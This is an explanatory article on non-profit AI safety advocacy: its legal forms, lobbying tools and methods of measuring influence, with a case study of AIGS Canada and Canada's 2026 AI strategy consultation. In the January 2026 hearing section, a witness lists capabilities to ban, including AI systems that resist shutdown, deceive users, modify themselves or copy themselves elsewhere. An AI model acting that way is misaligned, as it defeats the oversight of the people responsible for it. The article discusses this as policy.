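# Non-profit advocacy groups in AI safety policy

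## What advocacy groups do and how their influence is judged

Non-profit advocacy groups in AI safety policy are independent organisations that try to change what governments and companies do about advanced artificial intelligence. They write policy papers, draft bills, brief legislators, testify before legislatures, run public campaigns and, in the United States, spend money on elections. They deal mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans in practically all domains.

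The field is young. Katie Gibson observed in *What non-profits need to know about AI policy-making in Canada* (2024) that many governments began with policies meant to raise productivity and innovation, and turned to harms only later. Public attention came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 technology leaders including Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training powerful systems, and that November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Advocacy groups that had been marginal now had ministers and legislators to persuade.

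### Kinds of organisation

A civil-society organisation acts for a cause or a group of people and is neither part of the state nor run for profit. An advocacy group is a civil-society organisation whose main work is to change policy or corporate conduct. A hospital charity that answers one government consultation on AI belongs to civil society but is not an advocacy group.

AI safety groups focus mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control, while rights groups focus mainly on harms to privacy, equality, work and civil liberties. Gibson describes a tug of war between "safety" and "fairness", but acknowledges that this oversimplifies. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and other critics responded to the pause letter by saying that the real problem was what companies were already doing to workers and to social equality, not imaginary digital minds. The word "safety"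 has since broadened. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, the international scientific report on AI safety also covered bias, disinformation and environmental impact, and Gibson advised non-profits to adopt the word and press for definitions that include their own issues. A government that promises to act on "AI safety" may therefore give an AI safety group very little of what it wanted.

Think tanks produce research and recommendations, and rely more on expertise than on how many supporters they have. Many also campaign. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* treats AI policy as a contest over power and offers strategies for advocacy campaigns as well as proposals for regulation, so the institute is both a think tank and a rights group. Protest groups depend more on supporters. PauseAI, for example, recruits volunteers to demonstrate for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems,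 and needs attention more than access to officials.

Trade associations resemble advocacy groups in legal form but differ in whom they act for. US tax law also describes them as "not organized for profit", and Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal guide for the US Congress, that a business association may qualify for tax exemption even if it only lobbies for its members. Company-funded bodies are harder to classify. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, and much of its technical work would suit an AI safety group, but its members are the firms that regulation would bind. State AI safety institutes, which test models and advise ministers, are part of government. Britain set up the first, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI.

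Money and staff move between all these kinds of organization. A charity may depend on grants from people who grew rich in the AI industry, and a researcher may leave a think tank for a state institute and later return. The distinctions matter most where there is a risk of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Opponents accuse AI safety groups as well as companies of regulatory capture.

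### The tools

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) distinguishes four channels of influence: direct lobbying of policy-makers; outside lobbying, which tries to sway public opinion; influence over who becomes a decision-maker; and structural power, which businesses hold because governments care where they invest. An AI company that can build its data centres elsewhere has structural power even if it asks for nothing. Non-profits lack this power, so they must work through the other three channels or the courts.

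An advocacy group's cheapest tool is the written submission. A ministry or parliamentary committee opens a consultation, and anyone may respond before the deadline. Officials have no duty to follow the advice, and a popular consultation draws hundreds of responses, so any one of them is easily overlooked. If a submission is published, it leaves a dated record of what the group wanted, which later helps anyone trying to judge the group's influence.

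A group that testifies makes its case to legislators in person, and they can question it. The committee usually chooses the witnesses, so testifying is evidence of a group's standing as well as a chance to persuade. According to Chung, US tax law generally does not treat testimony as lobbying if the legislature officially requested it.

Some groups draft bill text. Legislators rarely have staff who know the subject, and a group with lawyers can give them clauses or a whole bill. Drafting leaves the clearest evidence of influence of any method, since a reader can compare the draft with the enacted law. The comparison can still overstate the group's influence, because opponents may remove the important provisions and leave the group's wording in the rest.

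In a private briefing, an advocacy group's staff meet a legislator or official, explain the risks and make a request. The legislator can admit ignorance or doubt, which few do at a hearing. Where lobbying registers cover such meetings, they typically list who met and what subject they discussed, but not what changed anyone's mind.

Open letters draw their authority from their signatories. They cost little and can quickly make a position respectable, but they don't bind anyone. Both AI safety groups and rights groups use them. Canadian civil-society organisations, for example, wrote one arguing that poor consultation on the country's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had left the bill without democratic legitimacy.

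Advocacy groups commission polls to show politicians that a position is popular. The group helps to choose the questions and decides which answers to publish, so the wording deserves as much attention as the percentages. Polls also complicate any later claim of influence, because if voters already wanted a measure, politicians may have followed them rather than the group.

In litigation, a group asks a judge to order or stop something. It can sue if it has standing (a legally recognised stake in the dispute) or file a brief in someone else's case. A win binds the other side, unlike a submission or letter, but a case takes years and the group does not control which point the judge decides.

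Election spending pays for advertising for or against candidates. It influences policy partly by affecting who wins and partly by affecting what sitting politicians expect to face in their next election. The 2026 US elections are the main test of this spending in AI policy.

All of these aim chiefly at the state. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study from the US policy institute RAND, examines what is possible where the state does not act. Drawing on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises, it identifies three useful roles for business and civil society. Companies that develop and deploy AI can manage technical risk, while large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia can reward safety through markets. Civil society figures mainly in the third role, keeping society stable and trust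 intact. Philanthropies, unions, professional bodies and community organisations could plan for job losses, pay for retraining, strengthen local resilience and give the public credible information about risks and benefits. Of these activities, only informing the public is close to what advocacy groups now do. The case for such work is stronger if legislation is far off. Another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), reports low expectations of comprehensive federal measures in the United States within five to ten years.

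### Legal forms and disclosure

A group's legal form determines which of these tools it may use and how much outsiders can learn about its money. In the United States, groups mainly choose between two sections of the tax code.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the organisation may not support or oppose any candidate and may lobby only to a limited extent. The default limit is vague, allowing lobbying as "no substantial part" of its activities. The US tax authority, the IRS, weighs all the circumstances, including staff and volunteer time as well as money, and a charity that goes too far can lose its tax exemption. Most charities can instead choose a test based only on spending. According to Chung, this test lets a charity spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest,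 up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. Only a quarter of that, $62,500, may go on appeals to the public to press legislators. Spending above either limit is taxed at 25%, and a charity that normally exceeds either limit by more than half loses its exemption. By one count from 2012, fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this test.

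The limits restrict charities less than they seem to, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence legislation. The definition generally excludes non-partisan research, discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific legislation, and contact with executive agencies about anything other than legislation. A charity can therefore publish studies of AI risk and argue with a regulator over guidance without using its lobbying allowance.

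A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit, and the IRS allows lobbying to be its only activity. It may also do electoral work if that is not its primary activity, though "primary" has no exact definition. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never finalised them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. The Alliance for Justice's *Election Year Activities for 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations* explains that, since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, a 501(c)(4) may pay for communications that urge a vote for or against a candidate if it does not coordinate them with the candidate. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are generally not tax-deductible. Some causes have both a 501(c)(3), which can attract deductible gifts for research, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbies.

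Neither legal status requires a group to tell the public much about its donors. A 501(c)(3) must report the names of its large donors to the IRS, but the public sees them only if the organisation is a private foundation. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has reported the size of large gifts but not the donors' names, which it keeps on file for the IRS to inspect.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may take money from individuals, companies and unions but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its communications with them. It must file regular financial reports that disclose its donors. If a donor is a 501(c)(4), the report names the 501(c)(4) but not that group's own donors. Election spending whose original donors are hidden this way is called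 dark money.

Canadian groups can operate as registered charities or as ordinary not-for-profit corporations. A registered charity can issue tax receipts to donors and, since Parliament changed the Income Tax Act in 2018, may do any amount of policy work that furthers its charitable purpose. It may not support or oppose a party or candidate. An ordinary not-for-profit corporation has more political freedom but cannot issue tax receipts. Both must register under the federal Lobbying Act once their staff lobby above a threshold, and must then report certain communications with senior officials, which makes Canadian lobbying comparatively visible.

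In the United Kingdom, an advocacy group is usually either a charity or a non-charitable company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. A charity may campaign for a change in the law to further its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or back a party. These restrictions do not apply to a non-charitable company. Either must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends above a threshold on campaigning that could influence an election. The statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a group whose own employees brief members of parliament does not appear in it.

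### Three measures of influence

A group has influence if the outcome moved towards what the group wanted because the group wanted it. Dür names three obstacles to measuring this: the multiple channels already described, the presence of opponents, and the many stages at which a decision can change. A group that prevents a worse outcome has had influence even if it seems to have lost. A group that shaped a proposal before publication may have no reason to lobby afterwards, so a researcher who starts looking only then will see no activity and infer that the group is weak.

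Preference attainment is the share of a group's stated demands that appear in the final decision, whatever the cause. More refined versions measure distance. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz studied 15 legislative proposals of the European Commission in four countries and compared each group's ideal position with the lead ministry's first position and the final national one. In symbols, with *g* for the group's ideal, *m₀* for the ministry's starting position and *m₁* for the final position:

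influence = |*g* − *m₀*| − |*g* − *m₁*|

One way to judge a group's influence is to check whether policy moved towards its position. This approach can detect secret lobbying, because the effects should appear in the outcome, and researchers can apply it to many cases. Its main weakness is that the group may have wanted a policy that was coming anyway. Simply counting the demands a group wins also treats them all as equal, so a group that wins the two it cares about and loses eight minor ones looks weak.

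*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that assessments of success also depend on whether the formula includes a reversion point, the state of affairs that would hold if no new decision were made. Another formula compares actors in pairs and gives the higher score to the one whose position was closer to the outcome. Dür objects that this penalises extreme positions because it ignores how far an actor pulled the result. In one such study of the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored only slightly above the oil-exporting countries. An AI safety group that demands a worldwide halt to superintelligence would score badly for the same reason, even if its campaign had produced a strict licensing law.

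Researchers measure attributed influence by asking groups about their own influence or each other's, or by asking outside experts. The method is simple and covers every channel of influence at once, but it measures reputation rather than influence itself. Some groups exaggerate their influence to please members, while others play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained of being weaker than the other. Experts tend to repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

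Process tracing uses documents and testimony to reconstruct the steps by which a demand did or did not affect a decision. A researcher looks at what the group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, and whether the result matched the demand. This is the only one of the three methods that examines the causal chain itself, and it lets the researcher consider rival explanations. Evidence for some step is usually missing, however, and a researcher can easily mistake that gap for a lack of influence. Researchers also apply different standards for what counts as influence. Oil companies once blocked a European compensation fund for pollution damage, which they had fiercely opposed, but the researcher who studied the case still judged them not particularly influential because they had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that verdict too harsh.

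Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and that measuring preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He recommends combining methods, but warns that their results may conflict. General lessons are harder to draw because most studies cover a single issue, while influence seems to vary considerably from issue to issue, as Heike Klüver, also writing on the EU, observed. One large US project, which Dür cites, followed 98 issues and found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success and that business was only slightly more successful than other actors.

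### An invented example

Suppose a ministry publishes a bill with ten disputed provisions, and an advocacy group takes a public position on each. If six of them match the group's positions in the final law, its preference attainment is 60%.

But the ministry's first draft already had five of those six in the form the group favoured. If each provision counts as 1 when it matches the group's position and 0 when it does not, the group's ideal is 10, the draft scores 5 and the law scores 6. The Schneider and Baltz measure is then |10 − 5| − |10 − 6| = 1. That leaves one provision to explain by tracing, which means checking whether the new wording appeared after the group submitted it, whether another organisation or an opposition party asked for the same thing, and whether an official with no reason to flatter the group remembers where the idea came from. If the answers are unfavourable, the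 group may have caused none of the six provisions, even though it attained 60% of its demands.

The subtraction can also understate the group's influence. Its staff may have persuaded the ministry of some of the five a year before the draft appeared, or its witnesses may have stopped a trade association from deleting two of them in committee. Each possibility needs its own evidence, such as an early briefing paper or a rejected amendment.

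Each of the nine cases below covers what the group asked for, how much of it was adopted, how much of it the decision-makers already favoured, and what documents and testimony can explain about the rest.

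## AI Governance and Safety Canada: a small group in Ottawa

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) is an AI safety group that urges the Canadian government to prepare for AI systems more capable than people. Its only full-time employee is its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié. AIGS says the government adopted the top recommendation of its policy papers two years in a row.

Tessari L'Allié recalls in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* (2026) that in the summer of 2022 only a few dozen people in Canada were interested in working on the risks of advanced AI. He had a one-year grant to find them and bring them together. He set up an online community and recruited a co-founder, Mario Gibney, who ran an AI safety meetup in Toronto. He incorporated AIGS as a not-for-profit on 4 April 2023.

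In November 2025, AIGS Canada's *Who we are* page listed a team of seven, a board of seven and four expert advisers. Tessari L'Allié and the policy lead, a lawyer named Kathrin Gardhouse, are on both the team and the board. A board normally supervises the executive director, so two of the seven directors help oversee their own work. This overlap is common in small non-profits, and the other five directors can outvote these two, but it gives donors weaker independent oversight.

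### Money

AIGS says individual Canadian donors fund it. Tessari L'Allié ruled out funding from the American foundations that pay for much AI safety work. Foreign money would have damaged the group's credibility in Ottawa, and the foundations, as charities, could not pay for the political work that was the group's main purpose.

The decision nearly forced the organisation to close. About 50 supporters funded its start in 2023, and AIGS hired two contractors, but talks with two large donors failed that summer. The contracts ended, and Tessari L'Allié worked unpaid, partly on borrowed money. By his figures, AIGS took in about C$40,000 in 2024 and C$80,000 in 2025, and when he wrote, it had C$150,000 earned or pledged for 2026. On 1 September 2025, its bank account was empty and it owed a supplier C$4,000. A fundraising email brought in C$20,000 the next day.

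More than 700 people have signed up as volunteers, though Tessari L'Allié says that even the best have only a few hours a week and that turnover is high. All these figures, along with his count of "dozens" of meetings with parliamentarians and officials, come from an article that ends with an appeal for donations. The federal lobbying registry could confirm some of those meetings, but it covers only paid lobbying, so it can omit much of the lobbying done by a group that relies on volunteers.

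### The dispute with The Logic

In November 2023 The Logic, a Canadian business news site, published *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), which presented AIGS as a small part of a rich international movement. *Doom, Inc* described the public warnings about extinction from AI as part of a "coordinated and well-funded" effort to persuade lawmakers and the public. Brownell traced much of the money to Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. She traced many of the ideas to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their careers and donations.

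Brownell reported that Tessari L'Allié had received two grants in 2022, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has links to effective altruism and gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Tessari L'Allié answered that the grants were for individuals, not for AIGS, and that AIGS did not accept foreign funding. He thought it fair to question people's motives, but described the effective altruists he had met as mostly "well-meaning nerds".

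Other Canadians in the article criticized the movement more harshly. Richard Sutton, an AI pioneer, said he had looked for an argument and found only people using every means to generate fear. Amir Hajian, of the Toronto company Arteria AI, objected that only large firms could afford strict safety rules, which would protect them from smaller competitors. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, but Hajian directed it at the companies that might benefit, not at AIGS.

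*AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."* appeared the next day. In it, AIGS complained that Brownell had examined the funders of AI safety without explaining the technical problems that worried them, and that she had left out how many experts and governments shared the worry. AIGS also argued that a hundred times more money went into making AI more capable than into making it safe, that effective altruism neither controlled AIGS nor caused the concern, and that people who thought humanity doomed would give up instead of proposing policies. On its news page, AIGS later described the article as trying to frame the movement as "financially motivated". Brownell wrote about shared funders and beliefs and did not use those words, though one of her interviewees recommended following the money.

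The comparison with industry spending is a weak reply, because a movement can be much poorer than its opponents and still take its ideas from a few donors. The grants, which AIGS did not dispute, mattered more than its answer suggested. At the exchange rates of the time, US$104,000 was more than AIGS's total revenue for 2024 and 2025, and it supported the founder while he built the community from which AIGS grew. But the evidence does not favour a financial motive. Tessari L'Allié, a former Green Party candidate, told Brownell that books he began reading in 2015, seven years before the grants, had convinced him that AI was a more important issue than climate change. He continued without pay after the grants ran out.

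### Three white papers

AIGS makes most of its demands in short policy papers it calls white papers, published in October 2023, June 2024 and October 2025. Each set a deadline less than a year and a half away. The AI Governance Tracker has pages summarising the 2023 edition, *Governing AI*, and the 2024 update. The 2025 edition is Tessari L'Allié's *Preparing for the AI Crisis*. The table lists the main requests.

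| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top recommendation | An expert team in the Privy Council Office | A Ministry of AI | A permanent task force on human-level AI, with the prime minister in the chair |
| Legislation | Improve and pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | The same, with its commissioner moved to the new ministry | Labels on AI output and a ban on "unacceptable capabilities" |
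| International work | Support efforts at the UN, G7 and OECD | Host talks while Canada leads the G7 in 2025 | Host a summit by early 2026 |
| Safety and governance research | More than C$500 million | More than C$500 million, and over 20% of a planned fund for computing power | More investment, with no figure |
| The public | Nationwide consultations | Nationwide consultations | Nationwide consultations |

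The Privy Council Office is the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. AIGS wanted the expert team there because it distrusted the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which had to both promote and regulate AI. The proposal a year later for a ministry had the same purpose.

By 2025, AIGS thought domestic policy could do much less. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* says leading companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people in the real world, in one to three years. Canada is unlikely to build it first and cannot protect itself from other countries' systems, so Tessari L'Allié concluded that Canada's only option was a global agreement. He thought Canada was well placed to broker one because it was stable, respected and not a leading competitor.

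### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act's main obligations fell on "high-impact" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. The bill predated ChatGPT, and in 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. In the meantime he launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage generative AI. According to the AI Governance Tracker, 51 organisations had signed it by March 2025. AIGS took part in the government's round tables on the code.

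AIGS sent its brief on the bill to the Commons industry committee on 3 November 2023. In it, Tessari L'Allié (2023) asked for a thorough rewrite and said he would set out what Canadians needed, then work with the committee on compromises. With more time, he would have preferred to take the Act out of Bill C-27 and start again after long consultation. He thought AI was advancing too fast for that, so he urged the committee not to abandon the Act.

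The brief divides AI systems into four categories:

- Systems with unacceptable risks, such as those able to design weapons of mass destruction, would face a moratorium. A developer could have it lifted in a particular case by proving beyond reasonable doubt that the system was safe.
- High-risk general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that can write malicious software or drive users to suicide, would need a licence. Developers would also have to report incidents, submit to audits, meet security standards and consult the public before deployment.
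- High-risk systems with a single purpose, such as algorithms used in hiring or the courts, would follow the rules already in the bill.
- Everything else, including film recommendations on Netflix, would be exempt.

AIGS also wanted to close gaps in the bill on open-source models, political parties, and the government and its contractors. A new Canadian AI safety and ethics commission would regulate every category except the exempt one.

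Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. No developer could easily meet it for a system whose abilities are hard to predict, so the moratorium might have been close to a ban. But the exemption for low-risk systems would have freed most Canadian AI businesses from any duty under the Act. Tessari L'Allié also advised against copying other countries. He considered the EU's draft AI Act too rigid, and expected the US threshold for regulating general-purpose models, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, to be out of date before a Canadian law took effect.

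He repeated the case in person before the committee in January 2024, and that June's white paper warned that there was no time to drop the Act and reintroduce it later. Parliament had still not passed the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and obtained a prorogation, which ended the parliamentary session and with it the government bills still under debate. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act had drawn heavy criticism from the technology sector. Civil-society organisations had also attacked the lack of consultation. AIGS therefore had few allies in either group while it defended a bill that it wanted to rewrite.

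The government's 2026 AI strategy did not revive the Act. Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes a preference for narrower measures, including a new privacy bill. AIGS therefore gained nothing in legislation, and policy stayed at the reversion point described in the first section. However, the bill died when it did because the prime minister changed, so its death is weak evidence of how persuasive the committee had found the brief.

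### A failed public campaign

In September 2024 AIGS decided that policy papers were too easy to ignore. Polls suggested the Conservatives would win the election due in autumn 2025, and Tessari L'Allié believed that neither Trudeau nor the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, would act without public pressure. AIGS launched the Coalition for Responsible AI on 30 January 2025 to make AI an election issue.

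Tessari L'Allié says the Coalition failed to get public attention. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau and called an early election, which cut the preparation time from ten months to three, and Donald Trump's return to the White House dominated the campaign. Tessari L'Allié also blames a communications supplier for getting little coverage and himself for taking on too much. AIGS paused the Coalition, although a volunteer planned to relaunch it later in 2026.

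The election result changed the group's tactics again. Tessari L'Allié judged that Carney, a former central banker, would respond better to a well-made plan from trusted advisers than to a public campaign. AIGS finished the 2025 white paper just as the government opened a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy, and hired a part-time coordinator to send hundreds of emails to MPs. Meetings followed, and then six invitations to testify before parliamentary committees.

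### The hearing of 26 January 2026

Tessari L'Allié testified for AIGS before the House of Commons ethics committee in January 2026. He said that the world recovers from a nuclear meltdown but might never regain control of an AI system that turned against people (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He asked the MPs for four things. Cabinet should make AI a top priority, as it did with COVID-19 in 2020. Canada should lead global talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. At home, it should support displaced workers, ban deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and strengthen defences against cyber-attacks. It should also hold public hearings across the country on what Canadians want from AI.

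Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified such urgency and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié conceded that present harms, including chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, did not in themselves justify action by the whole government. He said they mattered because of where the technology was heading. He pointed out that the leading companies said they were building smarter-than-human AI and that their chief executives thought it possible within two to five years.

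Barrett then asked whether Parliament should punish people who make sexual deepfakes or require technology companies to prevent them. Tessari L'Allié favoured both. Barrett ended by saying that, however catastrophic the potential risks, "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges". He made much the same point in the second hour, when the witnesses included the head of ControlAI, a British group also lobbying in Ottawa.

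Most of the members' other questions were also about current issues, including teenagers' use of chatbots, the labelling of AI output, dependence on American data centres, lost jobs, and how much water data centres consume. But Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked which capabilities a government should prohibit. Tessari L'Allié named systems that resist being switched off, deceive their users, modify themselves without notice, or copy themselves to other computers. He had developed this list for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

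Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, the member most interested in superintelligence, pressed the witness, Tessari L'Allié, to go further than his own white paper had. Thériault asked whether building better defences was a losing strategy if AI would eventually defeat them all. Tessari L'Allié agreed that in the long run only an international solution could work. He compared AI laboratories to companies developing a dangerous nuclear technology in downtown Montreal, which the police would stop. When Thériault asked whether a global agreement could quickly become a global ban, Tessari L'Allié said yes, or at least a pause. In 2023 he had told Brownell that AIGS was not calling for a pause, and the 2025 white paper only listed one among the subjects for negotiation.

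His answers on regulation were less settled. He told one MP that AIGS no longer called for much new regulation, because a good rule for today's AI might be obsolete in a month. He also said that existing regulators needed more money and power. Later he suggested a very general law that would let a regulator issue new rules practically overnight, but admitted that he could not say whether it would work. Both ideas differ greatly from the detailed licensing system he had proposed in 2023.

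Barrett's objection is compatible with everything AIGS asked for, which already included a ban on deepfakes. But a government that began with the measures against present harms could stop there, and AIGS would have won only the part of its programme it considers least important. The MPs' questions made that outcome look likely. For example, none of the MPs asked how a national conversation would work, and Tessari L'Allié had to bring it up himself.

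He had spoken to the heritage committee about AI and the creative industries in October 2025, and during 2026 he appeared before the industry committee, which had studied the failed Act. The invitations show that AIGS had gained some attention in Parliament. A commenter on his forum article, who had advised a senator interested in AI, recalled coming across the group's work in that job and assuming that the group was larger and better funded. The comment is a small piece of evidence for attributed influence, but it comes from an admirer and shows only that the work was noticed, not that it affected decisions.

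### Did the government adopt its top recommendations?

The claim that the government adopted the leading recommendations of 2023 and 2024 appears in the 2025 white paper, in the founder's article and on AIGS Canada's *Our Work* page. Tessari L'Allié adds that few other organisations were asking for these measures. He does not name the government body that fulfilled the 2023 recommendation, or cite a document or official linking either decision to AIGS.

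It is hard to find a government action that matches the 2023 proposal for a team in the Privy Council Office to monitor AI, inform the country's leaders, deal with the provinces and coordinate federal departments. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* lists what the government had done about AI by October 2025, and the list does not include such a team.

Two other bodies somewhat resemble the proposal. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* page describes a panel, launched in February 2025, that informs the government and the Canadian AI Safety Institute about risks. The panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, advises but does not coordinate departments, and it belongs to an advisory council under ISED, the department AIGS wanted to bypass. The public service's own AI strategy includes a Centre of Expertise, which Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants,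 describes as part of a central hub to support projects and share knowledge. The centre would help departments use AI, whereas AIGS wanted someone to warn the cabinet about it. The claim may still be true if the Privy Council Office took on AI specialists whom the white paper's list omits, but AIGS would need to identify them.

The 2024 recommendation is much closer to what the government later did. In May 2025, less than a year after AIGS proposed a Ministry of AI, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister, which gave AI the direct representation in cabinet that AIGS had asked for.

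The rest of the proposal fared worse. AIGS wanted the ministry to house the bodies that regulate AI, so that the same department would not both promote and regulate it. Solomon is minister of "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation" and is also responsible for a regional economic development agency. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Solomon describes the government's strategy as a way to help businesses adopt AI, keep more of its value in Canada, and protect people. The new minister's own job therefore contains the conflict of interest that AIGS hoped to remove. Because the Act had died, there was also no new AI regulator for a ministry to house.

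The proposal for a ministry can be split into three parts: a seat in cabinet, a home for regulators, and the separation of promotion from regulation. AIGS obtained one of them. A single yes-or-no score for the ministry would count the outcome as a success.

AIGS may not have influenced even that part. The United Arab Emirates had appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and France had given a junior minister responsibility for AI in 2024, so Carney's advisers had examples to copy. The timing also makes the group's influence less likely. While Carney was choosing his cabinet, AIGS was focused on the Coalition, which by its founder's account hardly anyone noticed. It began trying to persuade Carney through his advisers only after the election. An official might have read the 2024 white paper and passed the idea on, but only testimony or an internal document could establish that.

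Other organisations besides AIGS have also seen their advice reflected in a new institution. When the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in late 2024, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) wrote in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that it had many of the features that experts, including the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had recommended. When several organisations recommend similar things, each can truthfully say that the government did what it asked, even if none of them caused the decision.

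The demand for global talks has since made some progress. In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, Carney proposed an international "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). When asked that week whether AI posed an existential risk, Solomon said only that the government took all risks seriously. He also announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to develop safe AI.

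If Ottawa moves towards AIGS's position, the most obvious explanation other than AIGS's advocacy is Bengio's influence. He signed the open letters that made AI risk a public issue, chairs the government's advisory group and endorsed AIGS's plan for a national conversation. Ministers were already citing him as proof of Canada's leadership in 2023, when AIGS was a few months old. The executives' warnings in September 2026 are another possible explanation, since they reached every government at once.

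In November 2026, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, along with other countries and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). AIGS had asked Canada to host a summit and draft a treaty that could include a worldwide pause, so signing a declaration alongside developers meets only a small part of what the group wanted.

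## Canada's 2026 AI strategy: who was consulted and what came out

When AIGS finished its 2025 white paper, the Canadian government was asking the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. Many rights groups refused to answer and organised their own consultation. The government published the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It promised new privacy and online-safety laws and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but no general law on AI.

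### The 30-day sprint

The Government of Canada (2025) announced on 26 September 2025 that a "30-day national sprint" and an AI Strategy Task Force would help shape the strategy. From 1 to 31 October, the public could answer an online questionnaire. Task Force members consulted their own networks on eight themes and wrote reports.

ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists 28 members and describes them as coming from industry, academia and civil society. Going by the first post listed for each member, 12 worked for or advised companies or investors, and three led organisations that promote business or start-ups. Eight came from universities, including one student. The other five came from a union, a think tank, the First Nations Technology Council, the non-profit Digital Moment, and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Business therefore had 15 of the 28 seats, or 16 counting a professor who also founded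 a start-up programme.

The themes leaned further towards business, with ten members dealing with adopting, commercialising or investing in AI and four with safety and public trust. One of those four was the chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere. No member came from a civil-liberties organisation or an AI safety group such as AIGS. These figures cover only formal seats, and companies and non-profits could also meet the minister privately.

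Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that the Task Force was "skewed towards industry voices". A large group of Black academics wrote to the prime minister, Solomon and the other party leaders about the lack of a Black member on it. The government then hurriedly added a law student, according to Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*.

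Solomon said the Task Force was balanced in "all sorts of ways" and that people who were not on it could respond to the public consultation. He also defended the timetable for the strategy, which had been due at the end of 2026, because he thought a slower process would produce outdated policy. BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* quotes him as saying that governments suffer from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis". His ministry said its work included round tables and informal talks with civil society and unions as well as the questionnaire.

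In hindsight, urgency looks like a weaker argument for a short consultation. The strategy came out seven months after the consultation ended, so a second or third month of consultation need not have delayed it.

The government received more than 11,300 submissions, along with 32 reports from the Task Force members, according to Digital Journal. Officials used AI to sort the submissions, and some automation was hard to avoid with so many. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticised the resulting summary for giving little data or method. For example, the summary reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, but did not identify them or give their number. A group that had sent in a submission could not tell how many others had made the same demand, or whether the software had detected its own. The summary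 did report deep public scepticism of AI, especially chatbots, and concern about bias, misinformation and national security, according to Global News's *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026).

### The People's Consultation

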